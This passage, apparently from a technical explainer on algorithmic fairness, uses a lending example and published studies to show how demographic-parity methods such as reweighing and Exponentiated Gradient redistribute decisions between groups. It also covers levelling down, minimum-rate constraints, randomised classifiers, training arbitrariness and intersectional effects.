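A parity gap narrows when the disadvantaged group's selection rate rises, the favoured group's falls, or both. The lender in the earlier examples approves 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. Its model gives ten of the refused women a 40% chance of repaying and 20 of the approved men a 60% chance. The lender can narrow the gap from 24 points to 14 in several ways, each of which changes ten of these decisions. Where the lender picks people at random, the figures are averages.

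| Change | Men approved | Women approved | All approved | Approved and would repay | Parity gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 36 | 96 | 72 | 24 points | 52 |
| Approve ten more women | 60 | 46 | 106 | 76 | 14 points | 54 |
| Refuse ten more men | 50 | 36 | 86 | 66 | 14 points | 54 |
| Approve five more women, refuse five more men | 55 | 41 | 96 | 71 | 14 points | 54 |

The three changes give the same gap and the same accuracy, so no one can tell from those two figures alone whether any woman gained.

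A method that maximises accuracy will usually both approve more women and refuse more men, because each group has borderline cases where changing the decision adds few errors. To close the whole gap with the fewest errors, the lender has to refuse at least 14 men. It could, for example, approve the ten women and refuse 14 men, which adds 4.8 errors. If it refused no extra men, it would also have to approve 14 more women with only a 22% chance of repaying, which would add 9.8 errors in total.

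### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off only to reduce a disparity. Their main example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients for follow-up, which finds more cancers. If a gap remains, they can also stop flagging some white patients, which brings the two groups' miss rates closer but finds no additional cancers.

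Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which applies Exponentiated Gradient to decision trees on Census Income, and an AIF360 example of reweighing. Both methods raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the favoured group's. The researchers concede that these results do not show whether the losses were necessary.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured how eight methods, including reweighing, affected each group across 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model, with 20 runs each. Reweighing significantly lowered the favoured group's selection rate in 22 of the 32 combinations and never raised it. It raised the disadvantaged group's rate in 21 and never lowered it.

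| Rate | Favoured group, before | After reweighing | Disadvantaged group, before | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 48.9% | 44.6% | 34.8% | 38.5% |
| True positive rate | 70.4% | 64.6% | 60.5% | 66.1% |
| False positive rate | 33.4% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 26.7% |

This is redistribution, since the disadvantaged group gained. The favoured group can be expected to lose under reweighing, which moves both groups' positive rates in the training data to the overall rate. Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, but similar changes in rates can affect very different numbers of people. In Census Income, a change of four percentage points affects about 1,300 men but only 650 women.

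Cases where every group loses are better documented for images. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision equalised true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains the difference. Their own models still had a 9% error rate in training and treated the groups similarly on training and test data.

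Closing the gap can also lower both groups' selection rates on tabular data. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) tested seven other methods from AIF360 and Fairlearn in *Reranking individuals*. On Census Income, one method that replaces the features with a new representation cut the parity gap from 26 points to 0.5. The published rates imply that it did so by lowering the selection rate from about 33% to 0.7% for men and from 7% to 0.2% for women. Accuracy was still 77%, because most people in the data have low incomes.

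A legal settlement produced a similar problem at Meta, which agreed to reduce differences in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the disparity that the settlement measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's measures do not prevent this, because they set no minimum for the total number of views.

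Lowering the favoured group's rate is not always harmful. If past recruiters accepted unqualified men, rejecting such men corrects an error. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept levelling down where it removes an unjustified advantage in getting something scarce, such as university funding. Their objection is strongest for things that one person can have without depriving another, such as a correct diagnosis.

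### Minimum rates and fixed totals

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Lowering the favoured group's rate then doesn't help satisfy the constraint. They tested this on Census Income with separate thresholds for men and women. As they raised the minimum, the women's selection rate rose until it reached the men's, and then the two rose together. At the same level of disparity, this usually reduced accuracy more than an ordinary parity constraint did.

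Setting a lower minimum approval rate for women leads to fewer errors. Full parity with the fewest errors would mean approving 46% of both women and men. If the lender instead sets 46% as the minimum for women and still approves 60% of men, it makes 54 errors instead of 56.8. Women are approved at the same rate under either rule, but the minimum leaves a gap of 14 points. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the injustice is the gap itself or only the women's low approval rate.

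Exponentiated Gradient can enforce a minimum, because it fits the linear form that Agarwal and colleagues require:

−μ_women ≤ −0.46.

The user would have to write this constraint, because Fairlearn's `DemographicParity` does not set minimum rates. Reweighing has no equivalent setting.

Chen and colleagues tried another way to spare the favoured group. They applied the fairness method MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original model's decisions for everyone else. In 28 of 32 cases, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of MirrorFair applied to everyone. The parity gap was significantly larger in 16 cases and smaller in one. They also tried raising the disadvantaged group's selection rate to match the favoured group's, which gave lower accuracy than MirrorFair in 24 cases. Both approaches need the protected attribute for each decision and treat people differently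 because of it, so they face the same legal obstacles as group thresholds.

None of this is possible if the number of places is fixed. A lender with money for only 96 loans can approve five more women only by refusing five more men. Each refusal then frees a loan for someone else, so the objection that nobody benefits no longer applies. Exponentiated Gradient can enforce a fixed total with two more linear constraints, an upper and a lower bound on the number of approvals. With reweighing, the user can move a single threshold for everyone until the total is right, then measure the gap again.

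Comparisons between methods often ignore how many people each method selects. In tests by Goethals and colleagues on the Census Income dataset, the share of people selected ranged from 0.5% to 39.3%, depending on the method, while 23.9% of the people in the data have a high income. They argue that accuracy can't be compared across such different selection rates.

### What a random decision means for an applicant

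In the lender's 60/40 mixture of two classifiers, the ten women whom only the second classifier approves each have a 40% chance of a loan. Two of them with identical records will get different answers 48% of the time, as will one woman who applies on two different days. If she can apply three times, her chance of at least one approval rises to 78%, which favours people who know that reapplying may help.

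Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review attempts to reconcile group measures with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. A mixture satisfies this principle for identical applicants if a prediction means a chance of approval, because they all have the same chance. It violates the principle if a prediction means the decision they receive. A refused woman could reasonably ask why an identical woman was approved, and the lender could cite only the random draw.

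Sometimes a randomised classifier that satisfies demographic parity is more accurate than any deterministic one that does. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which only two deterministic classifiers satisfy demographic parity, one that accepts everyone and one that accepts nobody. Both are wrong half the time, while a randomised classifier with equal selection rates is wrong only three eighths of the time.

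A small example gives the same numbers. Eight men have identical records, and four of them would repay. Among eight women, four have strong records, of whom three would repay, and four have weak records, of whom one would. The lender wants to approve the four women with strong records, but to approve men at the same rate, it has to pick four of them by lottery. It then makes two errors among the women and an average of four among the men, or 6 in 16 overall.

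### Making the mixture deterministic

The lender can remove some or all of the randomness, with different effects on the gap and on the ten women.

| Rule | Parity gap | Errors | Does one person always get the same answer? | Do identical applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw for each application | 20 points on average | 52.8 on average | No | No |
| One draw per person | 20 points on average | 52.8 on average | Yes | No |
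| One draw per set of features | 20 points on average | 52.8 on average | Until a feature changes | Yes |
| Majority vote of the mixture | 24 points | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| Second classifier alone | 14 points | 54 | Yes | Yes |

A majority vote undoes the correction. The first classifier has more than half of the probability, so it decides every case and the original gap returns.

Making one random draw for each set of features gives identical applicants the same answer, but an applicant who asks for one dollar less may get a different one. If many people share the same features, they are also accepted or rejected together, so the actual gap can be far from its average. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier construction that preserves a random classifier's overall results but typically gives similar people very different predictions. The paper looks for procedures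 that treat similar people alike, which would also make it harder to gain from small changes to an application.

### Similar scores, different people

Even without a lottery, the choice of method can determine who benefits. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained several fairness methods on five datasets and tuned them to similar accuracy and disparity. For each method, they listed the people whose decisions differed from those of an uncorrected neural network. Fewer than 9% of the people on at least one list were on all of them. This overlap automatically shrinks as more methods are compared, and the demographic parity comparison included five, but the result still shows that methods with similar group scores can change decisions for different people.

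They also ran each method ten times. The table compares Exponentiated Gradient with group thresholds, both under demographic parity.

| Dataset | Exponentiated Gradient: decisions changed on average | Changed in all ten runs | Group thresholds: changed on average | Changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 18.9% | 0.06% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 0.16% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
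| COMPAS | 31.1% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Credit card default | 18.4% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Dutch census | 27.4% | 0.01% | 18.2% | 17.3% |

Requiring a decision to change in all ten runs is a strict test for a random mixture, because a decision that changes with probability 0.8 has only an 11% chance of passing. The figures reflect both the mixture's randomness and differences between training runs, and they include changes that any newly trained model would make. Even so, on four of the five datasets almost nobody was certain to be affected.

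More than 37% of Exponentiated Gradient's changes on Census Income went in the unexpected direction, approving men or refusing women. Krco and colleagues suggest that such changes may help to preserve accuracy. Another likely reason is that a classifier without access to sex has to rely on features that indicate it. Under the threshold rule given earlier, with λ = 0.3, a woman whose features indicate a 90% probability of being male needs a score of 74% to be approved, while a woman with a 10% probability needs 26%. The classifier would therefore refuse the first woman at 70% and approve the second at 30%.

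Goethals and colleagues prove that if the biased scores still rank people correctly within each group, the best decisions require only a separate threshold for each group. Reordering people within a group is justified only if bias has affected some of them more than others. Lenders that leave sex out of their decisions for legal reasons cannot set separate thresholds for men and women, so they may have to accept some reordering among women to narrow the gap.

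Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied the effect of the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run. On data from Brazilian university entrance exams, fairness methods including Agarwal and colleagues' reduced the average equalized odds gap from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. For the half of students with the most variable scores, scores varied much more between seeds with these methods than without them.

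A constraint can create this ambiguity by ruling out the single best model. In one of their examples, the most accurate cut-off has a disparity of 15 points, but the limit is 10. Two other cut-offs, one higher and one lower, meet the limit with equal accuracy and disparity. Anyone whose score falls between those two gets a different answer depending on which one training returns.

Long and colleagues measured the spread of scores, which probably exaggerates the difference in decisions between corrected and ordinary models. An ordinary random forest's score can move from 49% to 51%, which reverses the decision but produces hardly any spread. Corrected models gave scores close to 0 or 1, so a reversed decision produces a large spread. Averaging the scores of corrected models reduced the spread to the original level, but took 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on another dataset. The averaged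 models still had low disparity in the tests, but this is not guaranteed.

Neither study tested reweighing. If the learning algorithm has no random component, reweighing gives each person the same prediction every time, but this consistency does not make its choice of people better than another method's.

### Women of different races

A fairness constraint based only on sex does not determine which women gain. Suppose 80 of the lender's 100 women are white and 20 are Black, and it approves 32 of the white women and 4 of the Black women. If all ten additional approvals go to white women, the approval gap between men and women falls from 24 percentage points to 14, while the gap between white and Black women grows from 20 to 32.5.

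The usual remedy, treating each combination of attributes as a separate group, does not guarantee that every disadvantaged group gains. Chen and colleagues applied it to sex and race, or sex and age, in 12 dataset-model pairs and ranked the four resulting groups by their share of favourable labels.

| Group | Reweighing raised its selection rate | Reweighing lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
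| Second | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Least favoured | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The least favoured group never lost, but the third group lost as often as it gained. A group can lose if its share of favourable labels is slightly above the overall share, even when that share is far below the most favoured group's.

Krco and colleagues recommend also measuring disparity within other groups, such as age groups, because a correction for sex may leave older women behind. But with only 20 Black women in the test set, the lender could easily miss a 10-point change in either direction.
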